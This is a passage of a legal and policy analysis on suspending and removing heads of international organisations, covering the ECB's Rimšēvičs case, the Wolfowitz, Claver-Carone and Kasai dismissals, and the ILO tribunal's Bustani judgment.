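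According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), the test is whether there are "sufficient indications" that the governor has engaged in misconduct serious enough to justify the suspension. Nobody doubted that taking a bribe would be serious enough, so the case depended on the evidence.

| Source of the test | What it requires | When Latvia could have met it |
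|---|---|---|
| Latvian law, for dismissal by parliament | A conviction that has taken effect | Not by 1 September 2026 |
| The ECB's argument | A conviction by an independent court, with rare exceptions | End of 2023, if a first-instance verdict is enough |
| Kokott | A court judgment, or evidence that gives a firm conviction | Once it produced convincing evidence |
| The Court of Justice | Sufficient indications of serious misconduct | Once it produced enough evidence to support the accusation |

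Rimšēvičs's term ended in December 2019, and either of the first two tests would have kept him in office until then. The Court's test lets a state act in time, but its weakness is that nobody knows how much evidence is enough. A recorded conversation about money would probably be enough. It is less clear whether a single statement from an accuser promised immunity would be. The judges did not have to decide this, because Latvia gave them no evidence to assess. They also did not have to say how much proof a permanent dismissal needs, which ought to be more than a suspension needs.

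### The 44 documents

Latvia sent no evidence of bribery with its written pleadings, relying on a rule of Latvian criminal procedure that keeps investigation files secret. At the hearing on 25 September 2018, the Court asked Latvia for every document needed to justify the restrictions, gave it eight days to send them and urged it to choose them carefully.

Latvia sent 44 documents totalling about 270 pages. According to Kokott, they included the decisions naming Rimšēvičs as a suspect and charging him, letters between the authorities, requests for translation and a translator's note. Some of the longer items were duplicates. The documents described the accusation at length, but she found nothing in them to show that it was true.

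The anti-corruption office had apparently collected such material. Its decision of 19 February listed audio recordings, transcripts of telephone calls, witness statements, seized objects and inspection records. Latvia gave the Court none of it. Secrecy was a weak excuse, because the Court had pointed out that it could in exceptional cases keep evidence from the other side, and the ECB had offered to give up its own right to see the file. Latvia used neither option. Late in the proceedings it offered further evidence without saying what it was, and the judges refused it.

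The Court annulled the part of the 19 February decision that barred Rimšēvičs from his duties. The ruling did not cover the decision's other restrictions, including the surety and the travel rule.

The Court could do little to fill the gap itself. It has powers to hear witnesses and inspect objects, but Kokott thought it had no duty to use them when the state had not suggested that they would help. She also thought the Court could not question the anti-corruption office directly, because the defendant was Latvia as a whole. A reviewing court in this position depends on the state for its evidence. The burden of proof keeps this arrangement fair, because a state that withholds its file loses the case.

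### Back at work without a clearance

Rimšēvičs could return to work at once, and he again voted on the Governing Council. He served until his term ended in December 2019, and Mārtiņš Kazāks succeeded him. The annulment could not restore the time he had lost to the ban, just over a year of his six-year term.

He also lacked the security clearance he needed for some documents. The judgment had lifted the ban on performing his duties but had not given him a clearance. On Kokott's reasoning, refusing a clearance would count as relief from office if it prevented a governor from doing the job. A governor who can still read the economic forecasts and vote on interest rates would struggle to prove that. A refusal would hinder the head of an AI inspectorate far more, because much of the work would involve companies' secrets and classified material. A host state that controlled the clearance could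 achieve much of what a suspension does without formally suspending anyone.

### The immunity ruling

The criminal trial opened in November 2019 and soon stopped. Under a protocol to the EU treaties, EU officials have immunity from legal proceedings for acts performed in their official capacity. Kokott had raised this in 2018, suggesting that national authorities should not detain a member of the Governing Council unless it had first waived immunity. The ECB took a narrower view, arguing that the alleged acts belonged to the governor's job at the Bank of Latvia. In December 2019 the trial court decided to ask the Court of Justice about the immunity.

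On 30 November 2021, in Case C-3/20, the Court held that governors have this immunity for what they do as members of an ECB body, and that they keep it after leaving office. It does not cover acts outside those duties. National prosecutors or judges first assess which kind of act is involved. If they are in doubt, they must ask the ECB and follow its opinion. Where immunity applies, only the ECB can waive it. Immunity does not prevent the authorities from investigating and gathering evidence.

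This ruling stopped a governor from using his office to avoid answering an accusation. It complements the 2019 judgment, which stopped a state from using the accusation to keep him from his work. The ruling also took time, coming nearly two years after the trial court decided to refer the question.

### The criminal trial

At the end of 2023 a court in Jūrmala, near Riga, found Rimšēvičs guilty and sentenced him to six years in prison. It also confiscated property and, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026), barred him from state and municipal office for five years. The court sentenced the construction entrepreneur Māris Martinsons to five years in prison. On 1 September 2026 the Riga Regional Court upheld the verdict against both men, who deny the charges.

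LA.LV sets out the prosecution's account. In 2010 a shareholder of Trasta Komercbanka offered to pay for Rimšēvičs to holiday in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, in return for help with the financial regulator. Two years later the shareholder returned with a partner, and Rimšēvičs asked for €500,000, half before the regulator's decision and half after. He advised the bank, including on how to answer the regulator's questions about its liquidity and its foreign customers. But some of the regulator's decisions went against the bank, so the shareholders paid only the first €250,000, in cash. Martinsons acted as go-between in return for a tenth of the bribe. Prosecutors also said that Rimšēvičs laundered the money by secretly becoming a co-owner of a property in Jūrmala.

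Rimšēvičs said after the appeal that there was no evidence against him. According to nra.lv's *Arī otrās instances tiesa lemj, ka Rimšēvicam un Martinsonam jāsēž cietumā* (2026), he claimed that investigators had forced statements out of two detained witnesses at night, that both had since admitted this, and that the defence had asked for more than ten witnesses whom the court did not call. He said he would appeal again, and prosecutors said they would read the full judgment before deciding whether to appeal too. The first court had asked the police to open a case against one of the two original accusers for giving false testimony at the trial. If that testimony was a retraction, the judges may have believed the original accusation instead.

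### What the conviction changes

Rimšēvičs also asked why the Court of Justice had never received the evidence that Latvian judges found sufficient. He meant the question to help his case, but it does more to explain the 2019 judgment than to undermine the conviction. The Court of Justice found that Latvia had not supported its accusation, not that he was innocent. The guilty verdict nearly five years later does not change the fact that the 44 documents lacked the necessary evidence.

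Some of the evidence behind the conviction may not have existed when the anti-corruption office imposed the ban, so the verdict does not show exactly what the office knew at the time. In February 2018 the office alleged a bribe of at least €100,000. By June it had added new facts, and prosecutors later alleged a payment of €250,000 and added money laundering to the charges.

Even so, Latvia probably had enough evidence to pass the Court's test if it had sent its file. The list of recordings and witness statements suggests this, as does a November 2022 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights. ECHRCaseLaw's *Arrest and detention of former central bank Governor for 46 hours* reports that the court found his detention lawful, and not arbitrary, given the suspicion against him. A separate opinion in that case, recorded on Lexploria, discussed this finding alongside the 2019 annulment. The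 two rulings are compatible because the suspicion that justifies holding someone for 46 hours may be too weak to justify keeping a governor from his post for up to 22 months.

The annulment allowed a man whom two courts have found guilty of bribery offences to spend most of 2019 running a central bank and sitting on the body that sets euro-area interest rates. He was one of many members of that body, which limited the harm he could do there. The sole head of an inspectorate could do much more harm in ten months. The governor returned to office because Latvia withheld the evidence its own office said it had, not because the Court demanded a higher standard of proof. The Court had chosen the lowest of the tests put to it.

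A ruling more lenient toward Latvia would also have done harm. If the judges had accepted a description of the accusation as enough, any euro-area government could have removed an inconvenient governor by opening an investigation and keeping the file secret. That danger exists whether or not Rimšēvičs took bribes. Requiring a state to wait for a final conviction would have worked just as badly. Rimšēvičs was still preparing another appeal more than eight years after his arrest, and his term had been only six years.

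## The case for removal by a vote of member states

The argument for letting governments decide on removal starts from the fact that an organisation with a single head depends on governments' willingness to deal with that person. A court cannot compel that trust, even if it can reinstate someone, as the Court of Justice could with Ilmārs Rimšēvičs.

Governments choose the head, pay for the organisation and rely on the head's judgment. Mauricio Claver-Carone, president of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) from 2020 to 2022, was at odds with the US congressional committees that approve spending. According to The Brazilian Report, this blocked possible increases in the bank's capital. No international court could have ordered Congress to pay. Likewise, if states stop sharing information with the head of an inspectorate, a court ruling that she committed no misconduct will not make them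 start again.

A head can also fail badly without breaking any rule. Suppose a director loses her best inspectors through poor management, takes a year to publish findings that governments need within a month, and twice accuses a state wrongly because her team misread its records. Under the Cresson test, a court might well keep her in office until her term ends. Judges also lack a good standard for such cases. They can decide whether an expense claim was false, but to decide whether someone leads well enough, they would have to compare her with others who might do the job, as member states already do when they elect her.

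The charters of two large development banks let member governments remove the president and list no grounds for doing so. Under the World Bank's Articles of Agreement, the president "shall cease to hold office when the Executive Directors so decide". The directors represent the member states. The Inter-American Development Bank's charter, published by the Organization of American States, gives the same power to the bank's governors, who are mostly finance ministers.

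### Loss of confidence as a ground

Neither clause requires a reason, so loss of confidence is enough to dismiss either president. The US Treasury cited loss of confidence in 2022, when a spokesperson said Claver-Carone had created a climate of fear that "has forfeited the confidence" of the bank's staff and shareholders, according to DW's *Latin America bank directors urge firing Trump-era chief* (2022).

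Lost confidence in a leader can visibly damage an institution. In 2007, while the World Bank's directors were investigating its president, Paul Wolfowitz, his adviser Kevin Kellems resigned, saying the situation made it "very difficult to be effective" (Bretton Woods Project, *Wolfowitz affair approaches day of reckoning*, 2007). Soon after Wolfowitz announced his own resignation, the bank's evaluation chief told the directors that the leadership crisis had hurt the institution's image and credibility (World Bank, 2007). Outsiders can check whether staff have resigned or funding has stalled, so the vote doesn't have to be the only evidence of lost confidence.

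However, a large contributor that dislikes an inspection can cause the damage itself. It can withhold its payments, wait for the organisation to struggle, and then say that the head has lost the members' confidence. A treaty that accepts this ground should therefore require the accusing states to name what the head did to lose their trust, and the motion should fail if they can name only an inspection she was entitled to order.

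### Putting discipline into a vote

A treaty can leave the decision to governments and still control how they reach it. It can list the grounds for removal, including failures that no court would punish, such as a persistent inability to run the organisation. It can also require an outside investigation before any vote, so that a government with its own reasons for wanting the head gone has to wait for independent evidence. The head should see and answer that evidence before the investigators' report is final.

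A high voting threshold stops a single group of allies from removing the head on its own, though it also makes a guilty head harder to remove. A secret ballot lets a small state vote against a large donor's wishes without fear of losing aid. FIDH's *International Criminal Court Prosecutor’s removal* (2026) argues that the decisive secret ballot against Karim Khan showed that the demand for accountability extended beyond any one regional or political group. Secrecy works less well where votes are weighted by shareholding, because the total can reveal how a member with 30% of the shares voted.

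Governments used some of these safeguards in the three cases below, but never all of them. Takeshi Kasai ran the Western Pacific office of the World Health Organization (WHO), one of six regional offices whose directors the member states elect.

| | Wolfowitz, World Bank | Claver-Carone, IDB | Kasai, WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Seven of the bank's own directors | An outside law firm | WHO's internal investigators |
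| Main finding | Conflict of interest over his partner's pay | Probable relationship with an aide whose pay he raised | Abusive conduct towards staff |
| Vote | None; he resigned | Directors unanimous, then a majority of governors' voting power | Reportedly 13 to 11 in the region |
| Time from complaint or disclosure to outcome | About six weeks | About six months | 14 to 20 months |

Even the slowest of these took less time than the court stage alone of the Pinxten case.

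### Wolfowitz at the World Bank

By convention, the United States chooses the World Bank's president. According to Oireachtas (2005), the record of the Irish parliament, the directors endorsed Paul Wolfowitz as the only nominee, without a vote. His partner, Shaha Riza, already worked at the bank, so he arranged for her to move to the US State Department while the bank kept paying her. Her salary rose from about $133,000 to nearly $194,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Wolfowitz faulted for ‘damage done’ to the World Bank*.

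The directors set up their inquiry on 6 April 2007. On 14 May the seven investigators reported that the pay rises exceeded what the rules allowed and that Wolfowitz's part in them was a conflict of interest. They also asked the full board to consider whether he could still "provide the leadership needed". A court could have ruled on the conflict of interest, but the question about leadership was for the members.

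Wolfowitz had a real chance to reply. Probe International's *Communication from the Executive Directors of the World Bank* (2007) records that he received the draft report on 6 May and that the directors gave him extra time to comment. His side sent back an amended text to restore evidence that he said the investigators had left out. American Thinker's *World Bank Wolfowitz Report with Wolfowitz's Response* (2007) reproduces this text, which quotes the chairman of the bank's ethics committee telling Wolfowitz in October 2005 that the outcome was "consistent with" the committee's advice. Wolfowitz also defended himself before the board in person.

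The bank had never dismissed a president and had no rules for doing so. The Los Angeles Times noted that some of the bank's decisions needed 85% of the votes. If that threshold applied, the United States, with 16.4%, could have blocked a dismissal alone. European governments held more than twice the American share but wanted to avoid a showdown and preferred that the bank's president resign.

Paul Wolfowitz announced his resignation as World Bank president on 17 May 2007. In a statement carried in Scoop's *Wolfowitz Resigns as President of the World Bank* (2007), the bank's directors accepted his assurance that he had acted ethically and in good faith, and attributed mistakes to "a number of individuals". They neither endorsed nor rejected the investigators' report, according to Frontline's *Forced exit*, and critics said they had virtually condoned what he did. The directors resolved the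 crisis in six weeks but never decided whether Wolfowitz had broken the rules. John Dalli's resignation from the European Commission also left it undecided whether he had broken the rules.

### Claver-Carone at the Inter-American Development Bank

At the end of March 2022 an anonymous email accused Claver-Carone of a relationship with a senior employee who reported to him, according to Shalal and Garrison (2022). The IDB's directors hired the New York law firm Davis Polk, which delivered a 21-page report on 19 September.

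Davis Polk's lawyers considered the allegations against the bank's president separately, much as judges would. They found no evidence that he had retaliated against staff or knowingly broken travel rules to hide an affair, according to Goodman (2022), in *Ex-Trump official at major Latin American bank probed for workplace affair*. But they found evidence that he and a subordinate had been in a relationship before joining the bank, when both worked for the US National Security Council. At the bank, he raised her pay by 46% in less than a year, according to Martin (2022), in *IDB Board Unanimously Recommends Ousting the Development Bank’s Chief*. Goodman puts the increase at 40% and adds that other executives received similar raises. The president and the subordinate both denied the allegations.

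The lawyers had no direct evidence that the relationship continued at the bank. They reasoned that the pair's failure to cooperate "can be viewed as circumstantial evidence" that it did, according to Axios' *IADB president allegedly threatened to "burn" down bank over affair charges* (2022), and thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the two had broken the bank's rules. This is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. But Claver-Carone had also declined to hand over his work phone, offering a consultant's analysis of it instead. Members could fairly distrust a president who did that, whatever the truth about the affair, so loss of confidence was a better-supported ground for removal than the alleged rule-breaking.

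The right to reply was weaker than at the World Bank. Claver-Carone said that he had no chance to review the final report or correct its errors, although Bloomberg Línea's *IDB Chief Will Address Lender's Board on Probe into Alleged Relationship* reports that he was due to answer the directors in person. On 22 September, three days after receiving the report, all 14 directors recommended dismissal. The governors voted electronically, and by 26 September the votes in favour had reached the necessary majority. He ceased to be president that day, according to the bank's statement in Jamaica Gleaner (2022). Our Today reports that he told Reuters the bank had denied him due process and that he would take legal action.

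The IDB makes it easier to dismiss a president than to elect one. To be elected, a candidate needs the support of more than half of the 48 governors, and those governors must also hold a majority of the voting power. A dismissal needs only the majority of voting power. The United States has 30% of the votes and, by Martin's account, about three times the weight of Brazil or Argentina, so these three countries hold roughly half. With one or two more allies they could outvote everyone else, if enough governors took part for the vote to be valid.

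### Kasai at the World Health Organization

In January 2022 the Associated Press reported that more than 30 staff had complained to WHO's leaders about Kasai. They accused him of bullying and racism, which he denied. WHO suspended him that August. Investigators upheld four of the six charges, according to sources quoted in *WHO Fires Director of Western Pacific Regional Office for Abusive Behaviour* (Fletcher, 2023). WHO said he had the right to receive all relevant evidence and to respond.

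The region's governments then voted, reportedly by 13 to 11, to remove him. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Executive Board to Meet on Fate of Western Pacific Regional Director* (2023) describes this as the first such vote in WHO's history. The Executive Board of 34 member states met on 6 and 7 March 2023, and WHO announced his dismissal the next day.

A two-thirds threshold would have required 16 of the 24 votes and kept him in office, even though an investigation had found against him. The states that voted no may have doubted the evidence or wanted to please Japan, a major donor that led the opposition. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because WHO proposed to keep the Board's session closed and its documents confidential. Publishing the findings, with the complainants' names removed, would have made the votes easier to judge.

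WHO could use its own investigators because Kasai was not their boss, but investigating the Director-General is harder to arrange. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Approves First-Ever Procedure for Investigating a WHO Director General* reports that member states took six years to agree on a procedure. The procedure still relies on an internal office under the Director-General to recommend whether to begin an investigation. A draft procedure at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization would have an outside body investigate and the Council of member states make the final decision.

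### Pressure from large members

Two of these officials lost their posts despite support from powerful governments. The US Treasury Secretary told other governments that the facts did not merit Wolfowitz's dismissal, and Japan lost the vote on Kasai. Both cases support the argument for political removal, because member states held an official to account even though a major contributor objected.

The head of an inspectorate has more to fear from a powerful state that wants her removed. The three cases provide little evidence about that danger, because each began with allegations about how an official had treated staff or favoured a colleague, and none of the inquiries followed a damaging report about a member state. The official also left in all three cases, so they don't include any head who kept the job by giving in to a threat.

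Claver-Carone's case comes closest, since the United States, the largest shareholder, wanted him gone. Donald Trump had nominated him, but the Biden administration supported his dismissal, and his supporters called the investigation a political smear. International Business Times' *Trump's Pick For Latin American Envoy Was Fired From Bank* reports that Trump chose him as special envoy for Latin America after winning the 2024 election. The American view of him evidently depended on who was president. That does not make the dismissal wrong, because Brazil, which had supported his election, also came to favour action against him, according to Stabroek News' *IDB board sees ’emerging consensus’ that Claver-Carone should be removed*.

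Some evidence points to pressure on the governments themselves. In 2007 veiled American threats made it difficult for African ministers to call for Wolfowitz's resignation, according to an account on the website of SARPN, a southern African research network. The threats were meant to protect an official, but a government could use the same methods to gather votes against one.

### Whether a vote is only politics

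Critics of political removal say that governments will vote according to their interests whatever the evidence. Interests did affect all three cases, but the voters' interests also conflicted, and any majority had to include governments with different reasons for agreeing. If one state dislikes an official because of an inspection, the official should be able to find defenders among the states that wanted it. This protection is weakest where a few members hold most of the votes, or where one member pays for much of what the others need.

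Electing the head is also political, and few people think this makes the appointment illegitimate. Supporters of a vote can reasonably say that the members who judged someone fit to lead may later change their minds. The members still owe the official a fair account of the facts, and in each of these cases an investigation came before the decision. Governments could then argue about its findings as well as their alliances, and others could use the recorded findings to judge how those governments acted.

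The banks' founding texts required none of this, which weakens the reply. The World Bank's directors improvised their procedure during the crisis, and the IDB's directors chose to hire a law firm. A majority that wanted to remove an inconvenient president could have skipped the investigation and voted. The reply would hold when a powerful state is in a hurry only if the treaty made a dismissal invalid until an outside investigator had reported and the head had been given time to answer.

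## The chemical weapons chief removed by vote and upheld by a tribunal

In April 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted to remove its director-general, José Bustani, with immediate effect and without an investigation. He took the organisation to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which ruled 15 months after the vote that the dismissal was unlawful. The weakness of reviewing a removal after the vote is the delay. By the time the judges ruled, someone else had been running the OPCW for almost a year.

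### The American campaign

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General in May 1997. Three years later, the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year before it had to, extending his term to 12 May 2005. In letters to governments, which he circulated in OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), he described the early renewal as an American initiative and quoted the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, calling the organisation's record "very impressive" in February 2001. The OPCW later told the tribunal that some members already had doubts about his management at the time of the renewal and had backed him only because nobody else was standing. Bustani replied that a year would have been enough time to find someone.

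In January 2002 American officials asked Brazil to recall the director-general. Brazil answered that it was satisfied with his work and had no say in his future. On 18 February the American officials told two of his staff that he should leave within 30 days if he wanted to protect his reputation, and on 28 February they made the demand to him directly. The Congressional Research Service (2002) describes a sustained six-month effort to gather support, so the campaign may have begun well before he heard of it.

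Bustani said that both approaches broke the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on his independence. His objection to the approach to Brazil was well founded, because asking a government to recall him treated him as its delegate. It is harder to argue that the rules bar a member from ever telling a Director-General directly that he should resign. But according to Bustani, the United States coupled this request with a threat to withhold its contribution unless he left. The United States paid 22% of the budget, or about 12 million euros that year.

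On 6 March the State Department circulated a paper with some 30 complaints, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). The department's spokesman summed them up as financial mismanagement, demoralised staff and ill-considered initiatives. At the special session in April, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, added that Bustani disdained the Executive Council and had failed to match spending to income. Mahley conceded that Bustani was not solely responsible for the financial trouble and declined to "go into great detail about particular instances".

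He did make one specific charge. Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21* reproduces his speech, in which he quoted from a document that he said the United States had received privately on 5 April. In it, Bustani offered to let Washington choose his next deputy if the session could be avoided. That same day, Bustani had sent every member government a letter about resisting the wishes of large contributors. If the quotation is accurate, Bustani was willing to trade a senior post for his own job. The offer cannot explain the campaign to remove him, which was already months old, but it is an example of the concessions that a threat of dismissal can get from an official before a vote.

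In answer to the other complaints, Bustani wrote that the auditors had never reported mismanagement and that the organisation's chief financial and administrative officers had all been Americans nominated by the US government. He said the deficit in 2000 arose because one state had not destroyed its chemical weapons on schedule, so the OPCW could not carry out the inspections that state would have paid for. He also blamed the United States for insisting on too small a budget and for owing 1.6 million euros. He believed that his attempts to bring Iraq into the treaty had counted against him. A State Department official called it "silly" to suggest that the United States wanted him removed so that it could invade Iraq.

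Outside observers were divided. Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC, a London research centre on treaty verification, thought the American effort was clumsy but said that the organisation's management and transparency "leave a lot to be desired". Douglas Scott of the Markland Group, a Canadian disarmament organisation, found that none of the 30 complaints could be a legal ground for dismissal, and traced about a quarter of them to the inadequate budget. Both could be right, since an organisation can be badly run without its head having committed an offence. Disarmament Diplomacy's *New OPCW Director-General* (2002) reported that in September of that year many states and observers still considered the charges largely unsubstantiated.

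An inquiry could have established how much of the trouble was Bustani's fault. He offered to submit to an inquiry by any independent body, and by his account the United States refused. If its 30 complaints were sound, the United States should have had little to fear from an inquiry except delay.

### Two votes with opposite results

The United States first asked the Executive Council to pass a no-confidence motion calling on Bustani to resign by the end of March. The motion failed, and on 22 March the United States requested a special session of the Conference, which needs the agreement of one-third of the members. OPCW (2002) confirmed in April that enough states had agreed.

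| | Executive Council, March 2002 | Conference, 22 April 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstained | 18 | 43 |
| Absent | 1 | 2 |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of all 41 members | Two-thirds of those present and voting |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

The Council's 17 votes for the motion were 77% of the yes and no votes, so it failed there only because abstentions counted against it. On 2 April, Bustani wrote to the foreign ministers of states outside the Council, warning that an abstention in the Conference would help the motion and that anyone who wanted him to stay had to vote no. Even so, 43 states abstained, some perhaps because they were content to see him go without having to say so.

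Governments had little time to study the case. The American explanations in OPCW's *Explanatory Memoranda Regarding Items Three and Four of the Provisional Agenda* (2002) are dated 18 and 19 April, and the session opened on the 21st. The OPCW's Legal Adviser had also warned governments, in OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), that the treaty had no provision for ending the Director-General's term early. The adviser worked for Bustani, which gave governments a reason to discount the warning. OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), which 25 states sponsored, relied instead on the Conference's general power to deal with any matter within the treaty's scope. The only reason it gave was "the lack of confidence in the present Director-General".

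Bustani told the delegates that he could have left quietly with their praise. According to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he refused to resign because he wanted every member, "not only the most powerful", to have the right to oust him.

OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists how each state voted in the roll call. Every member of the European Union voted for dismissal except France, which abstained. No Latin American state voted for it. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against. In a statement that October, carried in Scoop's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chem. Weapons*, the United States said the Conference had agreed "overwhelmingly". The 48 votes for dismissal were 87% of the votes cast for or against, but they came from only a third of the 145 members.

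Money also affected who could vote. The session had 113 participants, but the record of the vote accounts for only 100. One of the missing 13 is Moldova, which had co-sponsored the motion. Unpaid dues probably explain most of the gap, because states that fall two years behind can lose their vote, and the Conference had a list of those in arrears. Disarmament Diplomacy reports that several states paid in the last days or hours before the vote. Brazilian newspapers alleged that Washington had promised to pay some of these states' dues, but an American official denied it.

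### How the tribunal took the case

The OPCW had accepted the ILO Administrative Tribunal's jurisdiction over staff disputes in July 1997, in a letter from Bustani, then its Director-General. It now argued that he was not a staff member, because its rules place staff under the Director-General's authority and he could hardly be under his own. The tribunal relied instead on the treaty, which refers to "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff". The word "other" implies that the Director-General is also a member of the staff. His benefits also came from the staff rules.

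The OPCW then pointed out that in 1999 UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, had added a clause to its head's contract giving the tribunal jurisdiction over any dispute between them. The OPCW argued that if such a clause was necessary, Bustani had no right to complain to the tribunal, because his contract lacked one. The judges replied that UNESCO had cleared up a possible doubt, and that this did not mean every contract without the clause excluded the tribunal's jurisdiction.

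The judges also had to address one of their own precedents, in which they had refused to rule on a resolution of the highest body of the International Telecommunication Union. The OPCW argued that they could not review a vote of its Conference either. The judges distinguished that kind of resolution from a decision to end one person's appointment, which is an individual decision. They held that the rank of the body that takes such a decision cannot exempt it from review.

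The tribunal's reasoning about staff is the weakest part of its judgment. It had held in earlier cases that it has only the powers conferred on it, and that it can hear a dispute outside those powers only if the parties expressly agree. The OPCW's rules also read as if they were written for people who work under a Director-General. But the alternatives the OPCW suggested to Bustani were negotiation, third-party mediation and arbitration, and all three would have needed the cooperation of the organisation that had just dismissed him. If the judges had declined the case, no court would have examined the dismissal.

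### Why the judges set the vote aside

The tribunal rejected Bustani's argument that the special session had been improperly convened, but it accepted his arguments on independence, the reasons for his dismissal and the procedure.

The judges treated the independence of international officials as a protection for the organisation as well as for the official, and they thought a head's limited term helps secure that independence. If the body that appoints the head can end a four-year term whenever it likes, the term only limits how long the head can serve and does not protect the head from dismissal before then. The judges called a power to dismiss the head at will "an unacceptable violation of the principles on which international organisations' activities are founded".

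This reasoning is persuasive for a treaty that fixes a term, forbids governments to influence the head and does not mention dismissal. It is less clear how the tribunal would rule on a founding text that allows dismissal at will, as those of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank do. The judges presented their principle as settled case law of all international administrative tribunals but cited no case for it.

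The tribunal's judges found the Conference's reasons "extremely vague". They were willing to assume that the majority agreed with the American complaints, but the decision mentioned only a lack of confidence. The 48 governments in the majority may have had quite different reasons, and a court cannot review reasons they did not record.

The judges required a hearing before an impartial body, and the OPCW had not given Bustani one. He had replied to the charges in writing and spoken before the vote, but only to the people who would decide, including his accuser. The judges did not say how strong the proof of misconduct would have to be, because nobody had tried to prove any.

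The judgment therefore did not clear Bustani of mismanagement. It also did not rule on his claim that the Conference had misused its authority by giving in to an American threat over money, because the judges had found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds and did not need to. They did write that the Conference "felt bound" to act at Washington's insistent request.

Their exception for grave misconduct is also narrow. An honest head who cannot run the organisation could apparently stay until the end of the term, unless the treaty listed incapacity or persistent failure as a ground for removal. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the tribunal would object to such a ground if an impartial body examined the evidence first.

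### Whether an employment tribunal should review such a decision

Lawyers interpreted the tribunal's judgment differently. The journal case note *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* says that, on one reading, the judgment is a new development in the law, because judges rarely review the acts of an organisation's political bodies. The note criticises the tribunal for treating Bustani as far as possible as an ordinary employee and only occasionally considering his constitutional role.

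Describing the vote as the end of an employment contract can also count in the tribunal's favour, because it let the judges apply the rule of law to a highly political act without announcing that they were doing so. On this view, the judgment is constitutional in substance because it limited what a majority of states may do to an independent office, and the crucial step was agreeing to hear the case.

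Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, gives more of the political background. She cites the tribunal's finding about the "insistent request of the United States" and mentions Robert Watson, a climate scientist and critic of the United States who lost his place on the UN's climate panel in the same week. The judges left the plea about American pressure undecided, so anyone who thinks that pressure was the real issue will find the judgment incomplete.

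Treating the dismissal as an employment dispute was defensible in 2003, when the alternative was no review, but it works less well as a permanent arrangement. Employment judges consider what the dismissed person has lost, which is mostly salary. The member states that wanted an independent inspector also suffered a loss, but they were not parties to the case. States that opposed the dismissal could not ask the tribunal to undo it, whereas the ECB's Governing Council could sue on its own account when Latvia barred its central bank governor from office. A treaty could give member states a similar right. It could also name the court expressly, as UNESCO's contract does.

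### Money or the job

Before the vote, three ambassadors worked out what dismissing Bustani would cost. Their figure was 217,335.12 euros, and the Conference accepted it.

The tribunal awarded him the salary and benefits he would have earned until 12 May 2005, excluding his representation allowance and minus anything the OPCW had already paid him when he left. It also awarded him 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. He had asked for one million euros for moral injury, which he intended to give to the OPCW's technical assistance programme for developing countries.

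The judgment gives no total for the lost salary, but it can be estimated from the salary of Bustani's successor. The OPCW set the new Director-General's net base salary at $142,813 a year, which comes to about $436,000 for the three years and three weeks that Bustani lost. With the other two sums, the total before allowances is roughly 440,000 euros at mid-2003 exchange rates, about twice the ambassadors' estimate.

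An award like this costs little to a government that wants a Director-General gone. The OPCW paid it from the common budget, so the American share would have been around 100,000 euros, less than 1% of what the United States paid the organisation each year. Brazil also had to contribute, although it had voted to keep him. In April 2002 the other members had to choose between a possible award of this size and the possible loss of 12 million euros a year. Damages would have to be many times larger to affect that choice. A treaty could charge them only to the states that voted for dismissal, but this would not work with a secret ballot.

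Bustani did not ask for his job back, and the judgment gives no reason. He had told the Conference he was not trying to cling to his position, and after the vote he said he was returning to Brazil's foreign service. Reinstatement would also have been very difficult by then. Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had taken over on 25 July 2002 for a full four-year term, and the OPCW would have had to remove him even though he had done nothing wrong. The tribunal's Statute allows it to award money where undoing a decision is impossible or inadvisable.

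The tribunal does sometimes give people their jobs back. According to Techrights' *EPO cases of the 133rd Session of the ILOAT* (2022), it ordered the European Patent Office to reinstate an employee whom investigators had wrongly accused of fraud. Reinstating the head of an organisation is harder because there is only one such post, whereas a large office can usually find room for one more employee.

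A February 2026 ruling shows how the tribunal now handles cases involving deputy heads. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala took over as Director-General of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2021 and told the sitting deputies that she would not keep them. Their terms ran until the end of September, but she offered to pay them only until June. Kanth (2026) reports in *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute* that two of them, Yonov Frederick Agah and Karl Brauner, each won three months' salary in compensation, the full amount they had claimed.

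The judges did not question the WTO Director-General's right to choose a new team. The staff rules allow her to end a contract when the organisation's needs make it desirable, and the judges held that she had done so and owed the indemnity that goes with it. The ruling is weak evidence about elected heads, because a superior dismissed these deputies under a written rule and no member states voted. It does suggest that where the rules permit a dismissal without fault, the tribunal will enforce the indemnity and let the dismissal stand. The ruling came almost five years after the notice, long after the deputies' terms had ended.

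Reinstatement would deter governments better, because it reverses the removal they wanted. But it only works if the ruling comes while the job is still open. Ilmārs Rimšēvičs could return to Latvia's central bank because the Court of Justice ruled within a year and nobody had permanently replaced him. At the OPCW, the deputy, John Gee, ran the organisation for three months until Pfirter arrived. Members could have kept reinstatement possible by leaving Gee in charge until the tribunal ruled. That would have meant almost 15 months under an acting head, which is a long time for an inspectorate, so a rule that keeps the post open would also need a deadline for the judges.

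Some heads in Bustani's position would rather take compensation than work with governments that had voted them out. Others would go back, and a government planning a dismissal could not know in advance which the head would choose. A right to reinstatement could therefore deter some dismissals even if few officials ever used it.

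## Removal rules for judges and the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court

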